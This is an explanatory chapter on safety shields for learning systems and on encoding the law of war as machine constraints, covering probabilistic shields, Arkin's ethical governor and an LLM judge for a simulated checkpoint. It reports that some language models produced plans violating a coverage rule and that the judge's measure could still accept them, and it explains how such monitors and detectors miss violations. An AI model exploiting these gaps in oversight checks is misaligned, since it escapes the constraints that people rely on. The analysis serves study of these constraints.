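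The method works backwards from the violation, so it can block an action long before anything goes wrong. The water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow, and up to 2 litres a second may flow in while the valve is open. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for it from a game with 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, a limit that was not written into the specification, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Blocking actions early would also matter for any weapon that its operators cannot recall after a certain moment, since the shield would have to rule out a violation before then.

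Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the resulting shield has two properties, correctness and *minimal interference*. Correctness means that, if the model is right, no agent used with the shield ever violates the specification, and the agent always has at least one permitted action. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Permission therefore means only that the shield detected no such danger.

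The researchers tested shields on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The car had to circle a block without hitting the walls. Without a shield it still crashed at the end of training, whereas with one it never crashed and also learned faster. In the submarine game, the shield enforced two rules about surfacing and left the agent's performance unchanged. Each shield with a reported computing time took two seconds or less to compute. The researchers knew the rules of these small worlds, so the tests show that the method works when the environment is modelled properly.

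### Masking a choice or correcting it

Engineers can put a shield before or after the agent's decision. A *preemptive* shield removes the unsafe actions, and the agent chooses from the rest. A *post-posed* shield checks the agent's choice, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe action. With the one-cell wind, an agent in cell 1 behind a preemptive shield can choose only "away". Behind a post-posed shield, it may propose "hold", but the shield replaces this with "away".

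Masking requires a learning algorithm that can choose from a shortened list of actions, and not all can. Correction works on a finished model, including one from a supplier who won't disclose how it works, because the agent needs no information about the shield. However, the agent may keep proposing forbidden actions. During training, engineers can penalise it for each proposal that the shield rejects, or give it the reward from the substitute action. Neither method guarantees that the finished policy contains no unsafe actions, even if the shield rarely intervenes any more, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training.

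A correcting shield also needs a rule for choosing the substitute action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves this rule to the user, who might choose a fixed action such as braking or doing nothing, the lowest-risk action, or the permitted action the agent values most. In a variant by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent submits a ranking of actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If none of them is safe, the shield picks a safe action outside the ranking.

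These rules have different results for software that proposes attacks. Under the first-safe-entry rule, the shield would replace a blocked attack with an attack on the next target down the list, which was allowed only because no constraint excluded it. If the substitute is always "no attack", a blocked proposal harms nobody and a person can examine it. Doing nothing always satisfies a specification that forbids impermissible attacks, so this kind of shield always has a safe action available before launch. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent default because it cannot simply stop.

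### Permitting a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable, however unlikely that is. In an uncertain environment this can rule out most of what the agent might usefully do. *Probabilistic* shields therefore permit some risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In symbols,

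risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*),

where *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *V*(*s′*) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from there. The sum runs over all possible next states. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

In the corridor with the one-cell wind, *V* is 0 for cells 1, 2 and 3, because an aircraft that always moves away never enters cell 0. *V* is 1 for cell 0. An aircraft holding in cell 1 enters cell 0 with probability 0.1 and stays in cell 1 with probability 0.9, so the risk of holding there is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The same calculation gives all nine risks.

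| | Towards 0 | Hold | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With δ = 0.05, the shield permits only "away" in cell 1 and forbids "towards" in cell 2. These restrictions match the classical shield's because every nonzero risk in the table exceeds 0.05. The aircraft never enters cell 0 if the model is right.

With δ = 0.2, the shield also allows the aircraft to hold in cell 1 or move from cell 2 towards 0, because each of these actions has a risk of 0.1. If the learned policy chooses to hold in cell 1 for ten steps, the aircraft stays out of cell 0 only if the wind never blows during those steps, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance of entering cell 0 is therefore about 65 per cent, even though the risk at each step is below the shield's limit of 20 per cent.

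### From a limit per step to a limit per mission

The risk formula assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the action being assessed, but the shield does not make it do so. At the next step the shield calculates the risk afresh, with no record of the risk already taken, so small risks add up. A hundred independent decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of a violation, give a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. Anyone who sets a threshold for a shield therefore has to say whether it applies to a single decision, a day or a whole campaign.

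Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the usual per-step shields give no guarantee about a whole run. They also prove that no shield can in general keep the probability of a violation within an overall limit and still permit every policy that respects that limit. In their example, the agent reaches one of two places with equal probability, each place offers a safe action and one that certainly ends in a violation, and the overall limit is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one place has a 50 per cent chance of a violation, which is within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause one. When the agent proposes the dangerous action in one place, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. A shield that permits the action in both places therefore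 allows a policy that exceeds the limit, and a shield that blocks it in either place interferes with an acceptable policy.

Somebody therefore has to choose which acceptable policies the shield will rule out. One method that Heck and colleagues propose builds a shield from logs of past behaviour. It adds one permitted choice at a time and rejects any that would break the overall risk limit. The result depends on the order of the log entries, because an early choice can use up risk allowance that a more useful later choice needs. This means the order of a log file can settle a question of policy, as the default threshold of a ranking system can.

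A shield can still limit the probability of a violation over the whole mission. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give each state a *safety level*, the highest probability of a violation allowed from that state onward. When the agent acts, it must assign a safety level to each possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by how likely each state is, may not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the smallest achievable probability of a violation from that state.

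Suppose the aircraft starts in cell 1 with a safety level of 0.2 for the entire flight. If it holds, it enters cell 0 with probability 0.1, where the level must be 1. The level *q* after a successful hold must therefore satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9*q* ≤ 0.2, so *q* is at most 0.111. After another successful hold, it is at most 0.012. A third hold would need a level of at least 0.1, so the shield forbids it and the aircraft must move away. Two holds carry a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, which is within the 20 per cent limit. The per-step shield with the same threshold would let the aircraft hold indefinitely.

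Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the limit applies during training as well as afterwards. They tested the method on tasks that included managing a data buffer, crossing a bridge over lava and a version of Pac-Man, with limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent. In every task, the shielded agent kept to the limit throughout. It also earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for meeting a constraint without a shield. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly on the bridge, where the obvious route was too dangerous.

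Heck and colleagues compared several shields on the same agents. One agent delivered goods by drone and ignored safety, which gave it a 24 per cent chance of a forbidden outcome. The table shows the results for an overall limit of 20 per cent.

| Shield | Chance of a forbidden outcome | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical, no risk permitted | 0% | 20.7% |
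| Limit per step | 24.0% | 100% |
| Limit per mission, built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Limit per mission, built during use | 16.0% | 53.8% |

In this test the per-step shield blocked nothing. In a battery-management task with a limit of 1 per cent, it again let everything through, and the chance of failure stayed at 48 per cent. In several other tests it was as strict as the classical shield. The mission-level shields kept to their limits and usually permitted more than any other shield that kept to its limit. They were also fast enough for use, handling at least 700 queries a second. There is a restriction on shields that learn in service. Heck and colleagues update theirs between runs, and they show that updating a shield during a run can let unsafe policies through, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself.

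These results make a per-step limit hard to defend when violations are grave and the system makes many decisions. They don't establish how large the limit for the whole mission should be. That question arises for any learned system that proposes attacks, and the law prohibits all deliberate attacks on civilians, so no rate above zero is acceptable for them.

### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee so far depends on the model being accurate. If the shield built for the one-cell wind with δ = 0.05 is used where the wind pushes the aircraft two cells with probability 0.1, it still permits "away" in cell 1, "hold" in cell 2 and "towards" in cell 3. The shield assigns each of these actions a risk of zero, but each has a 10 per cent chance of putting the aircraft in cell 0 at that step.

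The original construction makes this worse because Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that match the model. Their game counts any event the model ruled out as a win for the agent, so once such an event occurs, a shield built this way permits every action. If the aircraft holds in cell 3 and a gust carries it to cell 1, the shield then allows it to fly into cell 0. Such an event also proves that the model is wrong, so engineers can use it as an alarm and switch to a cautious default, but they have to build this in themselves.

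A shield with a correct model can also fail to restrict the system. When no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the actions with the lowest risk. If the model includes the two-cell wind and the look-ahead is unlimited, two gusts in a row will eventually carry the aircraft into cell 0 whatever it does. Every action in every cell then has a risk of 1, so the shield permits them all. Limiting the look-ahead restores the differences in risk between actions. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code, for instance, sets a maximum risk of 5 per cent within 15 steps.

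A shield can fail to prevent unsafe behaviour if its look-ahead is too short. In an experiment in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1 per cent of the final policy's runs were unsafe, the same as with no shield, while no runs were unsafe with a look-ahead of 100 steps or more.

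Brorholt and colleagues focus mainly on shields for environments that nobody has fully modelled. They assume that engineers know which events can follow which actions but not how likely each one is. As the agent explores, software estimates each probability as a range and computes a new shield from the latest estimates every 1,000 runs. A cautious version uses the worst value in each range. If the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, this version blocks the action until more data narrow the range.

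The results were mixed. In a task where the agent collected rewards close to a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced unsafe runs from 99 per cent without a shield to about 4 per cent, but the average reward fell from about 30 to about 8. In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in about 8 per cent of runs with the adaptive shield and 7 per cent without a shield, both above the shield's threshold of 5 per cent. The other aircraft moved at random, and the agent did not collect enough data to learn its behaviour. The shield also tended to keep the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, because unexplored routes looked more dangerous.

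An adaptive shield also needs experience of the actions it might block. Brorholt and colleagues found that a strict shield can prevent the agent from ever discovering that an action is safe, so they let the agent ignore the shield and act at random on a small share of steps. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a military force could not carry out unlawful attacks to gather data. The shield would have to learn from simulations or records, which may not resemble the next operation.

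Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, work with even less knowledge of the environment. They use data to estimate a set of states from which the agent can, with high probability, remain safe for a chosen number of steps, and they give a confidence level for the estimate. Their analysis assumes that the environment has a particular structure with known features and that each step of the look-ahead has its own independent data. The guarantee covers the evaluation of one fixed set. It does not automatically extend to a shield that engineers keep rebuilding from the same data, which they describe as a practical template that needs further certification.

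None of these learned models deals with an opponent who changes tactics. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the probabilities stay fixed while the agent learns them, but in war, people on the other side react to what the system does. Pranger and Könighofer's software can replace the probabilities with an adversary who always makes the worst choice for the system. This gives a stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on estimating how anyone will behave, but it also makes the shield block more actions. Even then, the adversary can choose only from the moves the engineers thought to include.

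A shield also depends on correct information about the current state. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, a *translation function* written by the user converts each observation into a state of the model, which is the shield's only input. At Minab, a shield with a perfect rule against attacking schools would still have allowed the target, because the outdated database entry did not show a school. Better proofs cannot fix this error, which occurs before the shield begins its calculation.

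Pranger and Könighofer add that shielding is rarely used even in reinforcement learning research, because building a model takes expertise that few practitioners have. Their software makes the rest of the work easier, but users must still build the model themselves. The experiments described here all took place in games, grid worlds and other simulations, so they cannot show how often a shield would fail in an operation.

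### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation has more practical experience with a related idea, *run-time assurance*. Heck and colleagues describe shielding as a counterpart to one form of it, the *simplex architecture*, which adds a fail-safe mechanism to a learning system. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, while a much simpler, well-tested controller stands by. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft, and switches to it before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers then need to trust only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

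The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control. In 2016 it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

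That count is good evidence that automatic intervention can work in real aircraft. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the times it intervened unnecessarily. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede the pilot" above preventing collisions, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. Commanders might similarly press engineers to loosen a shield on targeting software if it blocked many lawful proposals.

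The comparison is weaker for the information the monitor needs. In the F-16's case, the terrain stays as mapped, instruments measure height and speed directly, and one recovery manoeuvre suits almost every case. In targeting, whether a building is still a headquarters or a man is taking part in hostilities can change within hours, and no instrument measures it. The F-16's record therefore supports shields for physical limits, such as keeping an aircraft out of a forbidden zone, much more than it supports shields whose constraints depend on judgements about people.

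### What a shield does to a ranking

A shield placed after a ranking system removes the entries that break a constraint. The constraint may express a legal rule, as in the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots, or require that a person has approved the attack. The shield leaves the remaining entries in the order the model gave them.

The invented list from earlier has 6,700 people, of whom 1,800 are combatants. If a shield uses a reliable register of medical staff to remove 300 of the people listed, all civilians, it protects them from a serious error. The share of combatants among the remaining 6,400 rises only from 27 to 28 per cent. The 4,600 civilians still listed include teachers, drivers and police officers whom the model scored too highly, and the shield has no constraint that identifies them.

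When a shield removes people from a target list, it can also cause others to be added. If a headquarters expects a fixed number of names a day, the software will probably replace each person removed with a lower-scoring one whom nobody would otherwise have looked at that day. A force can avoid this by accepting a shorter list.

Under minimal interference, a shield passes every name that its constraints, applied to the data on record, do not exclude. If the screen marks these names "cleared" or "safe", an officer may wrongly take the mark as evidence that the person is a combatant.

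## Writing the law and rules of engagement as machine constraints

A shield enforces whatever specification its engineers give it, so someone must first rewrite the law of attack as statements a computer can evaluate. The best-known attempt is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for armed robots with US Army funding. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot's actions within the laws of war and its rules of engagement.

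### The ethical governor

Arkin's governor is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within limits. It sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the machinery that carries them out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as a separate module that intercepts signals from the rest of the system and examines those that involve lethal force.

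When the robot proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into short statements of evidence, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a medical facility". It accepts an identification of the target only if the perception software reports a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission.

The governor then tests these statements against its constraints. Prohibitions taken from the law of war sit in a permanent store, and two people must authorise any change to them. Rules of engagement sit in a temporary store that changes with each mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none applies, it still blocks the attack unless it finds an obligation, such as a rule of engagement that requires the force to attack enemy convoys. The robot therefore holds its fire when no rule applies,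 whereas a minimally interfering shield would allow the proposed attack.

An attack that passes both tests must also satisfy a table that matches the target's importance, rated from one to five, with four levels of expected collateral damage. The table allows no collateral damage for the least important targets and any amount for the most important. The governor searches for the least harmful way to attack, and if no way is acceptable, it blocks the attack. Whenever it blocks an attack, it reports to the operator which constraint was responsible.

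Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In the other, a convoy stood near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected every option that would damage either building and allowed one that might kill the people in the taxi.

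These demonstrations show that the logic works when the statements it receives are true. They don't measure how often the statements would be true in practice, because the simulation supplied them. Nobody tested what happened when the software mistook mourners for soldiers or when the hospital was missing from the map. Arkin's team called accurate target identification a major assumption of the research.

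The encoding also changed the law's requirements. The cemetery constraint was stricter than the law, which protects cultural property from attack but does not require sparing soldiers merely because they are near it. The top row of the table was more permissive than the law, because Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I sets no level of military importance above which an attacker can ignore whether the harm is excessive. Arkin's team described the table's values as purely hypothetical, so this is more a warning about such tables than a fault in a working system.

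### Objections from both sides

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, called the governor a "back-end system" because it depended on information from perception software that nobody had yet developed. He gave the example of Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radar signals and attacks any source that its database does not list as friendly. Harpy cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft site or a school roof, and neither could a governor that received only Harpy's data. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise argues that someone or something must classify the situation before any coded rule can apply to it.

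Despite this objection, the governor can still be useful as a filter, since even partly reliable inputs can let it stop some unlawful attacks. But it does not follow that a robot with a governor would obey the law. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) went further and concluded that fully autonomous robots would be incapable of meeting the standards of IHL. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2012, so neither that conclusion nor Arkin's optimism can hold for every rule. Whether software can apply a rule depends on what information the rule requires.

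*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), by contrast, objects that the governor could block so many legitimate attacks that the weapon became militarily useless. This objection points to a real weakness, though more in the users than in the software. The owner of a steam engine wanted Watt's governor to work, but *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* argues that the ethical governor restrains the very people who design and operate the robot. They have a motive to loosen it, and Arkin's format for constraints includes a switch that makes a constraint inactive.

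It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever meant to use the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback". He and a colleague later adapted the design for healthcare, to monitor interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

### Turning each legal test into a formula

Unlike Arkin, who began with a robot and added the law, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers began with the legal tests that commanders apply during the targeting cycle and asked what software would have to compute for each. Their position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describes a hypothetical system. They built no part of it and make no claim about how feasible its modules are.

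In their system, learned models list the available decisions, predict the results and score them. Explicit rules then test the scores, so that a reviewer can see which test a proposal failed. A decision *x* combines a target, a means of attack and a way of using it. It has a score *MA* for the expected military advantage and a score *IH* for the expected incidental harm to civilians.

The rule of distinction has no formula because it depends on the system's learned component. Kwik and colleagues concede that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, but they expect software to manage narrower tasks, such as telling military from civilian aircraft. A logical filter checks for weapons that treaties prohibit by comparing the details of each decision with a list of requirements.

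For proportionality, the software divides harm by advantage and compares the result with a threshold *p*:

if *IH*ₓ / *MA*ₓ ≤ *p*, the decision is legal; otherwise it is illegal.

To minimise harm, as Article 57 also requires, the software selects the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. The formula for choosing between objectives, under Article 57(3), compares two decisions *x* and *y*:

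if *MA*ₓ ≈ *MA*ᵧ and *IH*ₓ < *IH*ᵧ, select *x*; otherwise select *y*.

The system repeats the tests until the attack can no longer be recalled, because the duty to cancel lasts until then. It uses military advantage to rank the decisions that pass every test.

Two of the formulas do not match the law. Article 57(3) applies only when the objectives offer a similar advantage, but its formula selects an objective in every case. Suppose objective *x* scores 10 for advantage and 1 for harm, while objective *y* scores 2 for advantage and 5 for harm. Because the advantages are not similar, the formula selects *y*, which is worse on both scores. If an engineer swaps the labels, the formula selects the better objective instead.

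The formula for minimising harm works when every option attacks the same objective with the same effect, because the advantages are then equal and the lowest ratio of harm to advantage means the lowest harm. When the objectives differ, it can favour the more harmful attack. For example, an attack with a harm of 6 and an advantage of 20 has a ratio of 0.3, and one with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 4 has a ratio of 0.5, so the software would choose the first attack, which does three times the harm.

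An engineer could correct both formulas in an afternoon. A lawyer can find such mistakes on paper before any system uses them but could not find them inside a learned model, which is a good argument for writing the tests down.

### Sorting the rules

The difficulty of encoding a rule depends on how the software can establish whether the rule's condition is true, much more than on how complicated the wording is. A list of 3,000 protected sites is easy to encode despite its length, but the short rule "Do not attack a person who is surrendering" is hard.

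| Rule | What the software must establish | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack sites on the no-strike list | Whether the attack would affect a listed site | Data and a comparison |
| Stay within the permitted area and period | The place and the time | Data and a comparison |
| Keep expected civilian deaths under a ceiling | Whether an estimate exceeds a number | A comparison, once someone has made the estimate |
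| Do not attack a person who surrenders | Whether the person has clearly shown that intention | Uncertain perception |
| Do not attack a person whom wounds have left defenceless | The person's physical condition and conduct | Uncertain perception |
| Do not attack a civilian who takes no direct part in hostilities | What the person is doing, and often why | Uncertain perception and legal interpretation |
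| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | How much harm the expected advantage can justify | A judgement of value |

The first three rules are easy to write as constraints because two programmers with the same data would get the same answer. That answer can still be wrong if the list is out of date, as the American database was at Minab, and the software does not protect a site that nobody entered.

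These rules also differ from the law they implement. A hospital can lose its protection in narrow circumstances, for example if a force uses it to launch attacks and ignores a warning to stop. A constraint that forbids all attacks on listed hospitals omits that exception, so the software does not have to decide whether it applies. Anyone who believes it does must take the case to a person with the authority to change the list.

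A ceiling on estimated harm is also a matter of policy. If a commander sets it at five expected civilian deaths, an attack that would probably kill three civilians to destroy one empty lorry passes, although the harm may well be excessive. An attack expected to kill six might be lawful if the expected military advantage were great enough. The ceiling is still useful because it stops the most harmful proposals and sends them to someone more senior. A force can write it into its rules of engagement without claiming that it measures proportionality.

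### Rules that depend on uncertain perception

A rule about surrender, wounds or participation in hostilities can be written in one line of code, but working out how a machine can tell when the rule applies may take a research programme. Arkin's algorithm includes a branch for a target that has surrendered or been wounded, in which the robot holds its fire and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner, but nothing in the governor recognises surrender. Sharkey wrote in 2012 that a robot's sensors might establish that something was a human but not much else. Software can now detect raised arms or a body on the ground, but a man lying still may be wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle, and states disagree on whether a white flag means surrender.

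Direct participation in hostilities is even harder to write as a constraint because it can depend on a person's purpose, which a camera cannot record, as in the ICRC's example of the weapons thief. Intelligence about the thief might reveal his purpose, but an analyst would have to judge how reliable that intelligence was and whether the thief's conduct met a legal test whose limits are disputed.

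Sharkey adds that the law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could use, since Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The real obstacle is that software has to infer the membership and conduct that make someone a combatant, since it can easily handle the negation.

Engineers can at least encode what should happen when the evidence is incomplete. The rules "do not attack if the person is surrendering" and "attack only if the evidence shows that the person is not surrendering" give the same result when the evidence is complete. If smoke hides the person, software that treats a missing statement as false will allow the attack under the first rule and block it under the second. The second, stricter rule matches the Protocol's presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. It will also block a great many proposals when evidence is thin. This is the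 law's intended effect, but *Humanitarian Algorithms* criticises it.

Someone must still decide how strong the evidence has to be, but Arkin's certainty threshold at least makes that decision visible, so others can review it.

### Can software decide what is excessive?

Sharkey separates an "easy" proportionality problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to reduce the harm from an attack that someone has already decided to make, and the hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all. Software already helps with the easy problem, as the governor did in the convoy scenario. To show the limit of such software, Sharkey gives the example of an attack near a school with 200 children, where it might mean that 50 die instead of all 200.

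The best case for encoding proportionality can be built from the work of Kwik and colleagues. Commanders already compare harm with advantage, as the law requires, but the law does not specify how. Since it accepts a commander's qualitative and subjective assessment, it seems odd to demand more of a formula. Unlike an officer's private sense of how much harm is too much, a written threshold would also treat like cases alike throughout a campaign, and lawyers could examine it in advance and a court afterwards.

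The framework's problems begin with the scores that people give a set of possible results for military advantage, civilian life and other values. A learned model extends these scores to new cases. In an invented example, two attacks, A and B, have expected harms of 4 and 9, and *p* is 1.8. One team of annotators scores the advantage of A at 2 and of B at 6. A second team agrees that B offers more, but scores them 3 and 4.

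| | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 4 / 2 = 2.0 | 9 / 6 = 1.5 | A illegal, B legal |
| Second team | 4 / 3 = 1.3 | 9 / 4 = 2.25 | A legal, B illegal |

The two teams rank the attacks in the same order, but the verdicts are reversed. For the ratio to be meaningful, annotators would have to agree on how many times more valuable one advantage is than another, and then on how many lives a unit of advantage is worth. No treaty contains such a scale, so *p* has no legal content, and whoever chooses it makes the legal judgement in advance for attacks no one has foreseen.

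Commanders have no agreed scale either, and two of them may also reach opposite verdicts, which weakens any claim that human judgement is reliable here. But a commander judging a particular attack can ask what it is for, whether the objective still matters after this morning's news, and whether killing these civilians will turn a town against the force. The annotators could not ask these questions about the attack because they scored other cases earlier. The subjectivity that Kwik and colleagues cite as room for a learned model is an accountable person's judgement about the case at hand, and a model trained on annotators' scores replaces it with an average of other people's judgements.

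So a machine constraint can encode proportionality only in part. A low harm threshold can block proposals whose harm is high on any plausible scoring, but it cannot certify that the remaining proposals are proportionate. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) found no known ethical governor able to make the inferences that a proportionality assessment needs. Software has since become far better at inference, but it still lacks a scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

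### When the predicate is wrong

A rule that is easy to encode can still fail if the system misjudges whether the rule's condition is met. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of a learned system's proposals would endanger a protected object such as a school. The shield blocks every proposal for which a detector finds a protected object, but the detector misses 5 per cent of these objects. On average, the shield blocks 38 of the dangerous proposals and passes two.

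The shield has not malfunctioned. In temporal logic, its specification is

G ¬(attack ∧ detected),

or "at every step, no attack on anything near which the detector has reported a protected object". The shield has never broken it, and a proof of that would be valid. The law protects schools whether or not a detector has reported them.

Two is the average number of dangerous proposals that get through. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. This average also grows with the volume of proposals. If faster software gives the force 2,000 proposals of the same kind, 20 dangerous ones will pass the same shield on average.

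A second detector helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. Two independent detectors that each miss 5 per cent of dangerous proposals would together miss 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. If both look up the same outdated database, they miss the same schools, and the combined miss rate stays at 5 per cent.

The ranking system could push the miss rate among proposals well above 5 per cent. If the database wrongly records a few schools as military sites, the same error moves them up the list and gets them past the detector. Schools with correct records seldom become proposals. At a miss rate of 20 per cent, the shield would pass eight of the 40.

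Engineers can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. If it misses 1 per cent of protected objects but raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of the 160 harmless proposals, the shield passes 0.4 dangerous proposals on average and blocks 32 harmless ones. A person can look at those 32 again, but nobody can undo a strike on a school. The extra false alarms are easy to accept in deliberate targeting, where there are days to review them, and harder to accept when troops are waiting for support.

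### Checking a language model's plan against written rules

Arkin's team had to write each rule as a logical formula. Language models can process rules in ordinary English, so designers could skip that step and have a model check compliance. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, for a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots.

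The system has 30 written rules. Ten are rules of engagement, such as one that forbids violent force unless sensors confirm hostile intent. The others concern procedure and equipment, such as keeping at least one asset at every gate. When an operator types a command, software picks the three rules whose wording most resembles it. A language model receives the command, those rules and the state of the equipment, and writes a plan. The same model, given a different prompt, then acts as a "judge" and checks the plan against the rules before anything moves.

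Solanki and colleagues gave ten commands to each of four small open models. The table shows the share of missions that the judge counted as successful.

| Type of command | Gemma 2B | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unknown vehicle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recovery of coverage | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Several events at once | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
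| Conflict with a rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Gemma, the smallest model, also succeeded every time under a stricter measure that required every rule to hold and every action to occur as specified. LLaMA's success rate fell from 80 to 70 per cent under this measure. Gemma was also the fastest, taking 4.17 seconds from command to completion.

The samples are tiny. If each model ran each command once, the percentages imply that the last row covers only one command per model. None of the ten commands asked for an attack, and every test took place in simulation. The results therefore show that a small model can sometimes follow a short rule book at a checkpoint, but not that it could enforce rules of engagement in a targeting system.

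The command "Send all assets to the east gate immediately" shows the weakness of the judge. It conflicts with the rule that every gate must keep at least one asset, yet some models obeyed it and left gates uncovered. The strict measure recorded a failure, but Solanki and colleagues explain that the judge's measure could still accept the mission if it met the overall monitoring objectives. A prohibition has to hold even when those objectives are met. A program that counts the assets at each gate would have detected the violation without a language model.

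Using one model to both write and check the plan makes this worse, because it may well misread a rule in the same way both times, just as two detectors that share a database miss the same school. The retrieval step may also miss a relevant rule. The rule that guards must try to de-escalate before using force shares no significant word with "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate", so a search by wording may not find it. With 30 rules, the software could supply them all to the model instead of searching.

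Other designers deliberately soften the constraint. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter, not intended for weapons, that weighs staying close to the original action against a penalty for violations. Suppose a robot proposes to drive at 10 km/h where the limit is 8, and the penalty has a weight of 2. For speeds above the limit, the filter minimises (*u* − 10)² + 2(*u* − 8), where *u* is the speed, and so chooses 9 km/h, which still breaks the limit. Batzorig and colleagues want this flexibility for norms that are hard to state exactly, such as fairness and privacy, but it makes the filter unsuitable for enforcing a rule against attacking hospitals.

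Dividing the work by type of rule is more promising. Ordinary code can check lists, areas, times and counts, where its answer is exact. A language model can search the file for signs that a harder rule may apply, such as a report that mentions a clinic, and flag them for a person to review. The model could still miss a warning, which would be serious, but its approval would never release anything.

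### "Passed" does not mean "lawful"

An officer may read "passed" as "lawful". In the example with 200 proposals, 162 pass the shield if the detector raises no false alarms. Passing means only that the detector found no protected object. The shield does not test whether the targets are military or whether the harm would be excessive.

The standard reply is that a shield can forbid actions but not permit them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* distinguishes rules, which typically specify what a system may do in a given context, from constraints, which specify what must not happen. On this view, the officer is responsible for the error, and a shield that blocks 38 dangerous proposals out of 40 is clearly an improvement.

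The reply is logically right, but it describes a real system only if the default is no attack and a separate step must give permission. If no further step separates the shield from the weapon, passing the shield is permission. In Arkin's algorithm, an attack that satisfies the prohibitions, the obligations and the harm table goes ahead with no further decision by anyone. The proportionality formula of Kwik and colleagues returns the word "legal".

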